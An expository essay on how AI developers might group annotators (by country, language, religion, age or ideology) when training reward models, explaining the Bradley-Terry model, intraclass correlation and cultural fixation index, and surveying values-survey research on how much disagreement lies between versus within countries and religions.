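# Choosing how to group people when modelling whose preferences an AI serves

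## What it means to group people's preferences, and how disagreement is measured

Companies that build AI chat models train them partly on human judgments about which answers are better. People disagree in those judgments, sometimes because one of them was careless and sometimes because they differ in faith, politics or custom. A developer who wants to serve all of them has to decide, openly or by default, on a unit of grouping, which is the attribute used to group people, such as country, language, religion, age or political camp. Values surveys mostly group people by nation, as do many AI researchers who use those surveys, but the other attributes divide people quite differently. Comparing these options requires knowing roughly how human judgments shape a model and how to measure whether a disagreement is between groups or within them.

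### From people's choices to a single score

Grouping people's preferences starts with preference data. Usually, a person (an "annotator" or "labeler") reads a prompt and two candidate answers and marks the better one. This data is noisy, and the judge is often an AI model, according to *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026).

No developer can show people every answer a chat model might write. So developers train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number. The standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the numbers to the choices like this:

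P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score. A person has a 50% chance of picking A if the scores are equal, and about a 73% chance if A scores one point higher. Training adjusts the scores so that the predicted choices fit the recorded ones as closely as possible. The developer then trains the chat model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty that keeps it from changing too much from the original model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

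The formula contains only one reward function, r. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that the standard model treats every comparison as coming from the same preference mechanism. But real datasets pool anonymous annotators with very different tastes, values and expertise, according to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026).

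When one score covers people who disagree, it can depend on how many of them come from each group. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot about struggling with a loss. Some users want a reply that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one. To use invented numbers, suppose there are two groups of equal size, and 90% of the first prefer the spiritual reply, against 10% of the second. If a developer recruits equally from both, each reply is chosen half the time and the reward model gives them the same score, although hardly anyone in either group thinks they are equally good. If the developer instead recruits three people from the first group for each one from the second, the spiritual reply is chosen 70% of the time, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Its score is then ln(0.7/0.3)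 ≈ 0.85 higher, and training pushes the chat model toward the spiritual reply for everybody.

A lead of 0.85 would also arise if every person were torn and picked the spiritual reply seven times out of ten. So we can't tell from pooled choices on this one pair whether people disagree with each other or are each undecided.

A common fix, described by Liu and colleagues, gives each annotator a reliability parameter β and replaces the formula's right-hand side with σ(β(r(A) − r(B))). This helps with inattentive annotators. But the model still uses one r for everyone, so a person who firmly and consistently prefers the minority's reply gets a low β, much as a careless person does. Other methods fit separate scores for subgroups or individuals. Liu and colleagues think the harder problem is deciding beforehand whether the target should be an average, a subgroup's preference, a personal one or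 some robust aggregate, which no fitting procedure can settle.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's researchers listed the people whose preferences had shaped their model: the labelers they hired, the researchers themselves (since they wrote the labelers' instructions), and the customers whose prompts they used. They did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

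### Where a unit of grouping enters

The choice comes up at four points in the work, and nothing forces a developer to use the same unit at each.

Researchers have to choose how to group people when they recruit participants. For *PLURAL* (2026), a dataset on values, the researchers had five countries and needed fifteen more. To choose each one, they took the least represented bloc on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which sorts countries into cultural groups such as "Confucian" or "Protestant Europe", and sampled a country from it. Zhang and colleagues also grouped people by nation, but studied fewer countries in more depth. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for them in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and matched each sample to the national population on age, gender, education and region (and on race in the United States). YouGov did not match on religion or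 political ideology, so the sample will have the right mix of believers or conservatives only to the extent that those traits correlate with the ones it did match.

Researchers must then decide how much each answer counts. The European Social Survey (ESS), which has measured attitudes in mainly European countries since 2002, supplies weights that count people from under-represented parts of the population more heavily, and *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) uses them to compare AI models with respondents. These weights correct the balance within each country but don't determine how much each country should count relative to the others. PLURAL's list includes both Iceland and India, and weighting countries equally would give an Icelander several thousand times the weight of an Indian. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), which studies how a model's political position shifts with the language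 of the prompt, the researchers needed scores for languages but had them only for countries, so they averaged the country scores, weighting them by number of native speakers.

The choice of unit also matters when a developer reports how well a model performs. Suppose that 70% of a country's older people and 30% of its younger people say yes to a question, and that the two groups are the same size. A model that predicts 30% for older people and 70% for younger people still matches the national figure of 50%. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) raises the concern that country-level scores can look good because errors about subgroups cancel out.

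Finally, a deployed model can adapt to each user. One way is to tell the model the user's country, which *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests on four models. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether a model can instead infer a new person's preferences from a small number of their own choices. This approach is an alternative to grouping people by any unit, but a first-time user has made no choices for the model to use.

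### Five ways to sort the same people

The most familiar way to group people is by nation. Test designers write statements that begin "In Chinese culture", and one test, SeaExam, puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025) criticises grouping by nation because national labels obscure ethnic, linguistic and religious differences within each country, and because borders are political constructions.

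Language is another common stand-in for culture among people who build language technology. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 375 papers on culture in that field and found that researchers commonly vary the language of a prompt, either to probe a model or to nudge it toward behaviour that fits a culture. Language is convenient because developers can identify it from the prompt without asking the user. But countries with different cultures can share a language, as Egypt, Jordan and Morocco share Arabic. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) adds that many people have to use English for work but would still rather express their own values than American ones. Grouping by language can also hide differences between countries. The maps in *Clash of Languages* give all countries with the same main language the same value,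 whatever their people think.

In the example of the grieving user, people differ by religion. Neighbours can have different religions, and people on different continents can share one even if they have different nationalities and languages.

Modellers can group people by age, either as old and young or in finer bands. Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026), in *What Societies Are Polarized About*, placed 2.13 million people from 155 countries on five scales of political attitudes. The gaps between old and young, like those between other demographic pairs, were typically less than a quarter of the spread of attitudes within a country.

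How well political ideology summarises people's preferences varies by country, even though it groups people by their opinions. In the United States, Ibrahim and colleagues found a correlation of +0.54 between a person's social and economic positions, so "liberal" or "conservative" summarises a good deal of an American's views. Across the 96 countries they tested, the median correlation was 0.01. In a country near that median, someone's view of abortion is almost no guide to their view of redistribution, so a single left–right label summarises little.

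### Splitting the spread: the intraclass correlation

Take a question with a numerical answer, such as how justifiable divorce is on a scale from 1 to 10. Each person's distance from the overall average has two parts: the distance from the overall average to their group's average, and the distance from their group's average to them. Square these distances and average them over everyone, and the two parts add up to the total variance. The part that comes from differences between group averages is the between-group variance. The part that remains among members of the same group is the within-group variance. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the first as a share of the whole:

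ICC = between / (between + within)

At 0, all groups have the same average. At 1, everybody in a group gives the same answer, and only the groups differ.

For example, suppose the ICC for countries is 0.15 (measured values vary a lot with the question) and the total variance is 1. The between-country variance is then 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.39, and the within-country variance is 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.92. If one country is one between-country standard deviation above the mean and another is one below, their averages are 0.77 apart. The difference between a random person from the first country and a random person from the second has a mean of 0.77 and a standard deviation of √(0.85 + 0.85) ≈ 1.30. If the answers follow a bell curve, the person from the country with the higher average scores higher about 72% of the time.

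That is well above the 50% expected by chance, but the person from the "low" country still scores higher in more than one pair out of four. If country averages follow a bell curve too, only about one pair of countries in six is further apart on the scale than these two.

### When answers have no scale: the cultural fixation index

The answers to many questions can't be averaged, such as whether the nation's priority should be order, prices, free speech or giving people more say. Averages can also mislead. Brazil and Turkey score 38 and 37 on a well-known index of individualism, yet Brazilians vary more in their beliefs and values than Turks do. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020) give both examples in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology* and propose a measure that compares whole distributions of answers.

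They borrowed it from population genetics, where the fixation index measures how far two populations differ in the frequencies of their gene variants. The cultural version, CFST, treats each survey question as a place in the genome and each answer as a variant. For one question, let p stand for the share of people who give each answer. The diversity of a group is

H = 1 − Σp²

which is the chance that two people drawn at random from it give different answers. The index is the share of diversity that disappears when you draw both people from the same group:

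CFST = (pooled H − mean within-group H) / pooled H

Suppose 70% of one group and 50% of another group of equal size say yes. Across both groups, 60% say yes, so pooled H = 1 − (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.48. H is 0.42 in the first group and 0.50 in the second, with a mean of 0.46. The index is (0.48 − 0.46)/0.48, or about 0.04. Other pairs of equal groups give the following values.

| "Yes" in group 1 | "Yes" in group 2 | Pooled H | Mean within-group H | CFST |
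|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

For a yes/no question, this index equals the between-group share of variance, with yes coded as 1 and no as 0. When the two groups' shares of yes answers lie evenly on either side of one half, the index is the square of the gap between them, which is why its values look so small. A gap of 0.2 gives 0.04, and a gap of 0.6 gives 0.36.

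In the second row, one country would pass the proposal in a referendum by twenty points and the other would reject it by twenty points. That is about as clear as political differences between democracies get, yet 96% of the variance is still within the countries. So a gap between countries can be important even if it accounts for little of the variance, and people within each country can still disagree widely when the majorities are clearly opposed.

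Muthukrishna and colleagues averaged the index over many questions from the World Values Survey (WVS), which has covered countries across the world since 1981. They put Canada at 0.026 from the United States, and Egypt at 0.234. (Their paper also contains a formula for categorical answers that divides by the number of groups minus one. With two groups, that version gives double the figures in the table, so it is safer to compare published distances with one another than with the worked example.)

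Small shares also add up over many questions. In *Machine Learning Culture*, researchers trained a program for each of 59 countries to tell its people from Americans by their survey answers. Average accuracy was about 95%. Each answer is a weak clue to where somebody lives, but a long questionnaire contains many of them. This is compatible with the finding in *A New Way to Look at the Data* that groups overlap heavily on any one variable, whether researchers define them by country, age or religion.

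### From the group back to the person

A chatbot that knows only a user's country has to guess individual answers from it, which is much harder than guessing the country from a hundred answers. Inferring what a person thinks from their group's average is called the ecological fallacy. The sociologist William Robinson gave the classic example, using the 1930 US census. States with more immigrants had higher literacy, even though immigrants were less literate than people born in the country, because immigrants had tended to settle in states where people born in the country were more literate.

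Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had two language models answer 42 European Social Survey questions in place of real respondents from 30 countries. When the prompt gave only gender, age and birth year, the median correlation between one model's country averages and the real ones was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52. Within countries, though, the median correlation between the model's answers and the real people's never rose above 0.03 in the main experiment, while a plain regression on five demographic facts reached 0.21. Both models were small and well behind the current frontier, so a stronger one might do better with the same profiles. For any model, however, matching country averages does not show that it can predict individuals' answers.

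### Four tests for a unit of grouping

A unit of grouping can succeed in one respect and fail in another, so it helps to judge it by four separate tests.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) and the cultural fixation index (CFST) measure how much of the variance in people's answers to each question a grouping captures. The amount depends on the topic. Across political topics, Ibrahim and colleagues found that between 58% and 91% of the variation in attitudes lay within countries.

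A grouping can account for a respectable share of the variance in preferences and still be of little use for predicting one person's. At an ICC of 0.15, guessing the average for a person's country gives a typical error 8% smaller than guessing the overall average (0.92 against 1). To be worth much for personalisation, a grouping has to predict better than other easily obtained information about the user, including a few of their past choices.

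Variance is a bad guide to who is overlooked when preferences are averaged, and to how much that harms them, because it gives small groups little weight. Suppose 2% of a population all say yes to a question and everyone else is split evenly. If each group is weighted by its size, CFST is only about 0.02, and a developer who ranked units by variance would drop this one. Yet if the question is whether a reply insults the minority's religion, its members may have the most at stake. Some training methods protect the worst-off group instead of the average, but they can protect only groups that somebody has defined.

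The choice of grouping also depends on whether the developer can know who belongs to each group and whether it is legitimate to use that knowledge. Even nationality is less clear-cut than it looks. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) sorted the raters in DIVE, a dataset of safety ratings, into cultural zones. Zones based on country of birth helped to explain the ratings (p = 0.003), but zones based on nationality did not detectably help (p = 0.34). A chatbot can tell a user's language from the prompt and can often guess their country from the internet connection, but it has to ask about religion and politics or infer them. European Union data-protection law restricts the processing of both kinds of information, and many users would object to a chatbot that guessed their faith and changed its answers to suit, even if it guessed right.

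## How much of the disagreement in values lies between countries

Survey researchers have often split the variance in people's values into between-country and within-country parts, and the within-country part is nearly always larger. Their estimates of the between-country share range from about 1% to more than 30%. Much of that range comes from differences in what they asked about, and some comes from whether they compared individuals or group averages.

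### Countries differ most over sex and religion

Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025) made the widest comparison by subject, in *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* (*Journal of Cross-Cultural Psychology*). They calculated the ICC for country on each of 243 variables from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey (WVS), with 87,882 respondents in 59 countries. To sort the variables into subjects, they recruited 20 graduates from English-speaking countries and kept the items on which at least 60% of them agreed.

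The middle column below gives their average ICCs. The last column is a calculation from those averages. Pick two countries at random and one person from each: how often does the person from the country with the higher average also score higher? (This assumes that people and country averages both follow bell curves.)

| Subject | Share of variance between countries | Person from the "higher" country scores higher |
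|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% | 69% |
| Religion | 26% | 67% |
| Migration | 17% | 64% |
| Corruption | 17% | 64% |
| Economy | 13% | 62% |
| Science and technology | 9% | 60% |

A country's average is a poor guide to its people's views on science and technology. It is a better guide on sexuality, but even there, guessing the country average for each person gives a typical error only 17% smaller than guessing the overall average. The share of variation that lies between countries (the intraclass correlation, or ICC) never exceeded 50% in the study.

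Grouping the questions by the survey's own sections gives a similar ranking. Differences between countries account for less than 10% of the variance on the qualities people want in children and on membership of organisations, 11% on trust, and more than 15% on religious values and on which groups people would not want as neighbours. Family and religion, which social conservatives tend to mention together, are at opposite ends of the ranking. People in nearly every country rate family as important, while the importance of religion varies a great deal between countries. A developer who finds that countries differ on one "traditional" topic therefore can't infer that they differ on another.

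These percentages also depend on which countries are in the sample. When Palikot and colleagues added the European Values Study, which brought the total to 147,260 people in 88 countries, the new percentages correlated only 0.60 with the old ones. Adding many European countries changes which subjects seem to divide nations, because European countries disagree about different subjects than countries worldwide do. A company with users mainly in Europe should not use the global figures.

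The same study compared countries with larger and smaller territories: 7 cultural zones, 791 regions within countries, and 3,524 towns, villages and other residential areas. The ICCs for these units correlated above 0.92 with one another, so the subjects that divide countries most also tend to divide zones and towns most. The four units still capture different amounts of variance, because splitting a country into towns keeps all the variance between countries and adds whatever lies between towns. However, the samples for residential areas are small, with about 25 respondents each on average.

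### Basic values differ less than moral judgments

Countries look more alike on basic values than on judgments of particular conduct, such as divorce or abortion. Psychologists who study basic values ask people how much they care about broad aims such as security, pleasure or helping others.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analysed three datasets that measured values differently. The first covered 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, the second 42,359 people in representative samples from 19 European countries, and the third 84,887 people in representative World Values Survey samples from 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, relatedness and competence. Only conformity seemed to be shared within countries and to differ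 between them. Religious devotion also varied a good deal, and Palikot and colleagues cite the study for the figure that about 25% of the variation in being devout lies between countries.

Students and teachers may resemble their counterparts abroad more than they resemble other people in their own country, which would make countries look more similar than they are. This problem could affect the first dataset but not the two representative ones.

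How researchers score these questionnaires also affects how much countries appear to differ. The European questionnaire describes a series of people and asks respondents how much each is like them. Some respondents say "very much like me" to nearly everything. To correct for this, GESIS, a German social-science institute that documents survey scales, recommends centring the scores by subtracting each person's average rating across all the items. The centred scores show each person's priorities among the values. If everyone in a country rates every value half a point higher than people elsewhere do, centring removes that difference, whether it came from a habit of ticking high numbers or from caring more about all the values. Fischer and Schwartz report that they ruled out both such habits and the tendency to judge oneself against one's compatriots as explanations of their results.

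Two countries can agree that kindness matters more than power and still disagree sharply about whether homosexuality is ever justifiable. A chatbot will face that disagreement when a user asks how to respond to a son's coming out.

### Work values, and a difference in what researchers counted

Management researchers have debated this question for longer than AI researchers have. In 1980 Geert Hofstede compared IBM employees in many countries, and his national scores for values such as individualism became a standard way to represent culture. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) pooled 558 studies that used his framework, covering 32 countries or regions, and found that about 80% of the variance in values lay within countries. Differences between countries accounted for 16.6% of the variance in individualism, the lowest share, and 20.8% in power distance (how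 far people accept inequalities of power as normal), the highest, according to a North Carolina State University summary, *Study finds nationality is not a good indicator of work-related cultural values* (Shipman, 2016).

Those percentages measure something different from the ones for migration or corruption, because Taras and colleagues had no individual answers. Each data point was the average of one study's sample, such as a class of students or a firm's managers. The 80% is therefore variance among the averages of different samples from the same country, and it leaves out disagreement within each sample.

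The country share is far lower for individual answers to questions about the same values. Taras and colleagues cite Hofstede's own figure of 4.2% and a reanalysis of his data by Gerhart and Fang that put it between 1% and 7%. Hofstede's respondents all worked for one company, so they may have been more alike across countries than their compatriots are. *Culture as a consequence* (Steel and Taras, 2010), a meta-analysis of 508 studies, puts the within-country share at up to 90%.

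When pooling the studies, Taras and colleagues also merged countries where data were scarce, treating all the Arab countries as one unit and most of sub-Saharan Africa as another. Any differences among the merged countries then count as differences within a "country", which lowers the share attributed to differences between countries.

### What averaging does for nations

Some researchers accept that individuals vary widely within countries but still think the nation is the right unit. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, whose map of cultural blocs guided the choice of countries for PLURAL, held that differences between nations are much larger than those within them. That contradicts every ICC above if it is a claim about individuals, but it can be true of country averages, which are what their map shows. The map's two axes account for more than 70% of the variance in ten indicators. This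 is variance among country averages, though, and averaging removes all disagreement between people in the same country.

Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021), in *On “Nationology”*, give the fullest argument for working with averages. They argue that culture is by definition collective, so splitting the variance among individuals is the wrong approach. They compare a nation to a gravitational field that pulls its people towards a central tendency. Individuals differ from that tendency for arbitrary reasons, and averaging cancels out these differences, which they call the "miracle of aggregation". Using WVS data, they show that nations capture most of the variation in values once people's values are averaged by town or region. Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology*, also separate the study of societies from the study of individual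 minds, and think that confusing the two has held back research.

An invented example shows how averaging produces this result. Suppose the total variance on a question is 1, of which 0.10 lies between countries, 0.02 between regions of the same country, and 0.88 between people in the same region. Countries then account for 10% of the variance. If we use regional averages instead of individual answers, with 100 respondents in each region, the variance between countries and between regions stays the same, but averaging divides the individual part by 100, leaving 0.0088. Countries now account for 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.02 + 0.0088), or 78%, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

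The same arithmetic gives the reliability of a national average. If n people answer in each country, then

reliability = n·ICC / (1 + (n − 1)·ICC)

Reliability is the share of the variance among measured national averages that reflects real differences between populations rather than chance in who was sampled. It is also the expected correlation between two sets of national averages from separate samples. With 1,000 respondents per country and an ICC of 0.10, reliability is 100 / 100.9, or 0.99. The table compares this with how much the country average helps in guessing one person's answer.

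| ICC | Reliability, 10 people per country | Reliability, 100 people | Reliability, 1,000 people | Reduction in typical error when guessing one person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.5% |
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 5% |
| 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 17% |

So the defenders are right that national averages are real and that surveys can measure them well. Even at an ICC of 0.01, a thousand respondents per country are enough to rank countries fairly dependably. But the last column doesn't depend on the number of respondents, so interviewing a million people in each country would measure the averages almost perfectly without making the developer any better at guessing what any one citizen thinks.

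I object more strongly to calling the individual part "noise". Some of it is noise, but it also includes the disagreement between devout and secular neighbours, or between left and right, and averaging cancels that just as thoroughly as it cancels careless survey answers. If half the people in a country want a spiritual reply to grief and half want a secular one, a large survey will reliably put the national average at 50%, which describes almost nobody's preference.

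### Averaging by region and averaging by occupation

Averaging does not always make differences between nations dominate. In the data of Taras and colleagues, every data point was already an average, yet nations accounted for about 17% to 21% of the variance. With an ICC of 0.10 and random samples of 100 people, nations would account for 92% of the variance among the sample averages.

Some of the shortfall must come from method, because the samples span decades and several questionnaires. The samples also differed in who was surveyed, since many studies covered a single kind of person, such as students, clerks or top managers. Shipman reports that occupation accounted for 50.1% of the variance in power distance among sample averages, against 20.8% for country. This doesn't make occupation a good predictor of individual views, because sample averages leave out the disagreement within each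 sample. A town contains all these occupations, so averaging over its inhabitants hides the differences between them. The same happens with any groups that are mixed evenly across the units being averaged. Differences between countries survive averaging by town or region, because each town or region lies inside one country.

Another well-known argument for nations has the same difficulty. In 2012 Michael Minkov and Hofstede used a clustering program to group 299 regions in 28 countries by the similarity of their WVS answers. Regions of the same country mostly ended up together. In sub-Saharan Africa, where colonial powers drew many borders with little regard for who lived there, 58 of 64 regions clustered with the rest of their country.

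van Pinxteren (2019), in *National Culture and Africa Revisited*, points out what regions can conceal. If two ethnic groups live in equal proportions in both regions of a country, the regional averages will match however much the groups disagree. He therefore repeated the analysis with ethnolinguistic groups in place of regions, using the 2014–15 round of Afrobarometer, a survey of public attitudes across Africa. He kept groups with at least 50 respondents and compared their answers to 32 questions.

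Of 187 ethnolinguistic groups in 26 sub-Saharan countries, 126 (67%) clustered with others from their own country, compared with 91% of the regions in Minkov and Hofstede's study. The two studies cover different sets of countries, but the gap remains in the five they share, where 41 of 47 regions (87%) and 20 of 32 ethnolinguistic groups (63%) clustered with others from their own country.

Countries vary widely around the average. All twelve of Liberia's groups fell in one cluster, while Uganda's fourteen were spread over nine clusters and Zambia's four were each in a different one. On this evidence, a national sample might be enough for Liberia, but a developer using one from Uganda would want to know which groups the respondents came from.

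His questions measure values imperfectly. Several concern the president's performance or the state of the national economy, and people judging the same president and economy may agree for that reason alone. Ethnic groups may also disagree about a president for reasons that have little to do with values, so the direction of the bias is unclear. Still, two thirds is a lot of national clustering for countries whose borders are often dismissed as arbitrary.

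### Errors that shrink or stretch the gap between countries

Survey answers don't measure people's values exactly, and none of these splits accounts for that. Two kinds of error push the country share in different directions.

The first is random. Someone may rate divorce 6 out of 10 in March and 8 in April without having changed their mind. Such slips are unrelated to country, so they hardly move the national averages in a large sample, but they do make compatriots look more different from one another than they are. If R is the share of the total variance in answers that is not random error, then

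corrected ICC = observed ICC / R

Error in people's answers matters for the figures by subject because Palikot and colleagues calculated an ICC for each question separately and then averaged the ICCs. Averaging each person's answers to several related questions first would have cancelled some of the error.

Suppose a quarter of the variance in answers about sexuality is random error, so that R is 0.75. The country share then rises from 31% to 41%. If 40% is error, it rises to 52%, and most of the real disagreement lies between countries. For science and technology, the same 40% of error would raise the share only from 9% to 15%. It is therefore safe to say that most disagreement lies within countries for most subjects, but for sexuality this depends on how carefully people answer.

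The second kind of error is systematic. A question may mean something different in different countries, in which case it lacks what survey researchers call measurement invariance. They usually test for it with a model of this form:

answer = τ + λ × value + random error

Here "value" is what the researcher wants to measure, λ is how strongly the answer depends on it, and τ is the average answer of people whose value is zero. The weakest form of invariance requires only that answers to the same questions depend on the same value in every country. A stronger form also requires each question's λ to be the same in every country, which lets researchers compare how values relate to other things, such as income. To compare national averages, they also need each question's τ to be the same.

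If a translator picks a slightly harsher word for "justifiable" and everyone in that country answers half a point lower as a result, the country will look half a point stricter than it is. A bigger sample won't help, because the added respondents will read the same word. The reliability formula counts the error as a real national difference, so the country's average can have a reliability of 0.99 and still be wrong.

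Errors of this sort usually inflate the country share, although they can hide a real difference if they run in the opposite direction. They aren't rare. Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values arranges ten values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other. When Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012) pooled 318 studies that used his questionnaires, the countries fell into eight clusters, two of which clearly didn't fit the circle. One of those two consisted of East European samples from the European Social Survey. For those countries, it's doubtful that a difference in average scores measures a difference in values.

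A developer who collects preferences between AI answers faces the same problem. When asked to pick the more "respectful" reply, annotators in two countries may interpret the word differently, and the reward model will learn that difference as if they had different preferences.

### Countries have moved apart on moral questions

The country share also changes over time. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) compared answers to 40 WVS questions from 406,185 respondents in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1, averaged them by country, and measured the spread of the averages in each wave. The spread grew on 27 of the 40 questions.

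Country averages spread apart most on questions about individual freedom and obedience. Between the first wave and the last, their standard deviation rose by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for the importance of teaching children obedience. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the between-country variance for homosexuality grew almost sixfold. If the variance within countries had stayed the same, a country share (ICC) of 0.08 would have risen to 0.34. A country share near a third on questions about sexuality may therefore be fairly recent.

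On these questions, average answers became more permissive in Europe, Oceania and the Americas, and changed little in Asia and Africa. Some countries moved in opposite directions. When first surveyed, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the most recent surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did. On divorce, Australia moved from 0.45 to 0.74 on the scale from 0 to 1, while Pakistan moved only from 0.10 to 0.15.

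The set of countries in the survey changed over the years, so newcomers could have widened the spread even if nobody changed their mind. Jackson and Medvedev checked this with 33 countries that supplied data in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. These had diverged too, but across all 40 questions the typical country was only about 0.01 further from the global median than in the 1990s. The large increases were in a handful of moral questions. For the seven questions that diverged most, the spread grew mainly over the first five waves and levelled off over the last three.

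Over the same decades, neighbouring countries became more alike in their values. Countries of similar wealth held similar values throughout the period, but geographic distance increasingly predicted how much two countries' values differed. If a developer can sample only a few countries, choosing one per region is therefore more defensible than it would have been in the 1980s, and sampling only rich Western countries is less so.

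## Religion, ethnicity and language compared with nation in values surveys

Religions, major languages and many ethnic groups cut across national borders, so unlike regions and towns, they can be used to test whether a cross-border grouping would work better than nation. In surveys that record several of these attributes, people's values differ more by nation than by religion, and several times more than by ethnicity. Few studies isolate language, but some found clear differences between neighbours who speak different languages but share a country and a labour market.

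### Sharing a religion and sharing a country

White, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan (2021), in *Cultural similarity among coreligionists within and between countries*, compared religion with nation using World Values Survey (WVS) answers from 243,118 people in 88 countries. They grouped respondents by country, religious tradition and level of religious commitment, then measured the distance between groups with the cultural fixation index (CFST), the share of diversity in answers that lies between groups rather than within them.

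People who shared a religious tradition and a level of commitment gave more similar answers than people who didn't, both within and across countries. But country mattered more, and in UBC Psychology's *Q&A* about the study, Norenzayan describes the cultural differences between countries as "much larger" than those between religious affiliations.

Together these findings imply that people who share both a country and a religion have the most similar values, followed by compatriots of different religions, then people of the same religion in different countries, then people who share neither. On average, a Thai Buddhist's values will be closer to a Thai Muslim's than to a Chinese Buddhist's, and closer to a Chinese Buddhist's than to a Chinese Christian's.

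Some of this similarity could be trivial, since people of the same faith tend to agree about God and prayer. But the survey also covers subjects such as politics, money, law and raising children, and when White and colleagues repeated the analysis without the overtly religious values, people of the same religion still resembled one another. The similarity also remained after they controlled for demographic characteristics, government restrictions on religion, and the geographic and linguistic distance between groups.

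These survey results don't show that religion causes the values. People whose views clash with their church may leave it, which would make the remaining members more alike even if the church changed nobody's mind. This problem matters to a developer who wants to predict how values will change as a country secularises, but one who only wants to know which groups disagree can ignore it.

### Why cluster analyses give religion almost no role

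Minkov and Hofstede's *Nations Versus Religions* (2014) compared 121 religious groups in 56 nations, using 16 survey questions about personal values and what children should learn. It found that nation had a much stronger influence on the answers than religion.

In *Do religions account for important cultural differences?* (2022), Minkov and Kaasa clustered 100 religious groups, from 19 religions in 27 African countries, by their answers on topics such as gender equality, homosexuality, foreigners and the role of religion in politics. Only one group consistently fell outside its own country's cluster, and no cluster brought together people of one religion from different countries. Muslims were not generally more conservative than other Africans, though they were marginally less egalitarian about gender. Minkov and Kaasa conclude that religion has a negligible effect compared with nation.

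Clustering can show that nation is a stronger influence on values than religion without showing that religion is a weak one. In an invented case with two countries, two religions and two questions, the countries' averages differ by 1 point, only on the first question, and the religions' averages differ by 0.6 points, only on the second. Each religious group is then 0.6 points from the other group in its own country and at least 1 point from any group abroad. A clustering program will sort all four groups by nation, even though religion accounts for 26% of the variance between them (0.6² / (1² + 0.6²)).

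Besides clustering, Minkov and Kaasa compared the variation directly, which is better evidence, and found that most of the differences between religions were not statistically significant. They chose Africa because it is the world's most religious region, where they expected any effect of religion to be easy to see. This reasoning works for differences between traditions, such as Islam and Christianity, but less well for the difference between devout and secular people, because a region where nearly everyone is religious has few secular people to compare. Africa also has few followers of non-Abrahamic religions, as Minkov and Kaasa acknowledge. Their result is therefore a good reason not to treat "African Muslims" as a single group, but it is weak evidence about the effect of religion in France or India.

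### A religious label hides how religious people are

White and colleagues found that people with little religious commitment resembled one another across countries and differed from the highly religious. A survey that records only whether someone is Catholic or Muslim cannot show this difference, because it groups people who attend services every week with people who rarely attend.

How committed people are to religion may matter even more than which tradition they follow. *Religion and global cultural diversity* covers 640,110 people in 117 countries. Countries differed 5 to 10 times more in how important people considered religion than in how important they considered family, politics or work. Some of the divergence in religious traits came from differences between Christians, Muslims, Jews, Buddhists and Hindus, but a large part came from how strongly individuals engaged with religion,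 whatever their tradition.

*A Threat to the Occident?* compares Muslim immigrants with Christian and non-religious natives in Belgium, France, Germany and Sweden. In all four countries, both religious groups agreed more than the non-religious with statements valuing conformity, tradition and security. They also agreed more with statements about universalism (concern for the welfare of all people), although the researchers had expected Christians to agree less. Muslims scored close to the non-religious on pleasure-seeking, while Christians tended to score lowest. These are raw averages, so differences in age or education may explain some of the gaps. Still, a developer who recruited Christians and Muslims to represent both sides of religious disagreement would leave out the non-religious, who differ from both groups on several values.

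Asking annotators how often they attend services might therefore be more useful than giving them a longer list of faiths. But denomination is still relevant. White and colleagues found that the distances between denominations within each world religion reflected their shared history, so a single "Christian" label also misses some differences in tradition.

Followers of the five religions with a worldwide presence (Christianity, Islam, Buddhism, Judaism and Hinduism) had quite similar values, and differed more from followers of small folk religions, such as ancestor worshippers and pagans, than from each other. According to LSE's *Religion binds people culturally across geographic borders* (2021), Christians, Jews and Buddhists were fairly close to non-religious people on many dimensions, while Hindus, Druze and ancestor worshippers were far from them. Most Hindus live in India and most Druze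 in a few Middle Eastern countries, so some of that distance may reflect nationality. But if small faiths are the most distinctive, a random sample will contain very few of the people whose values differ most from everyone else's.

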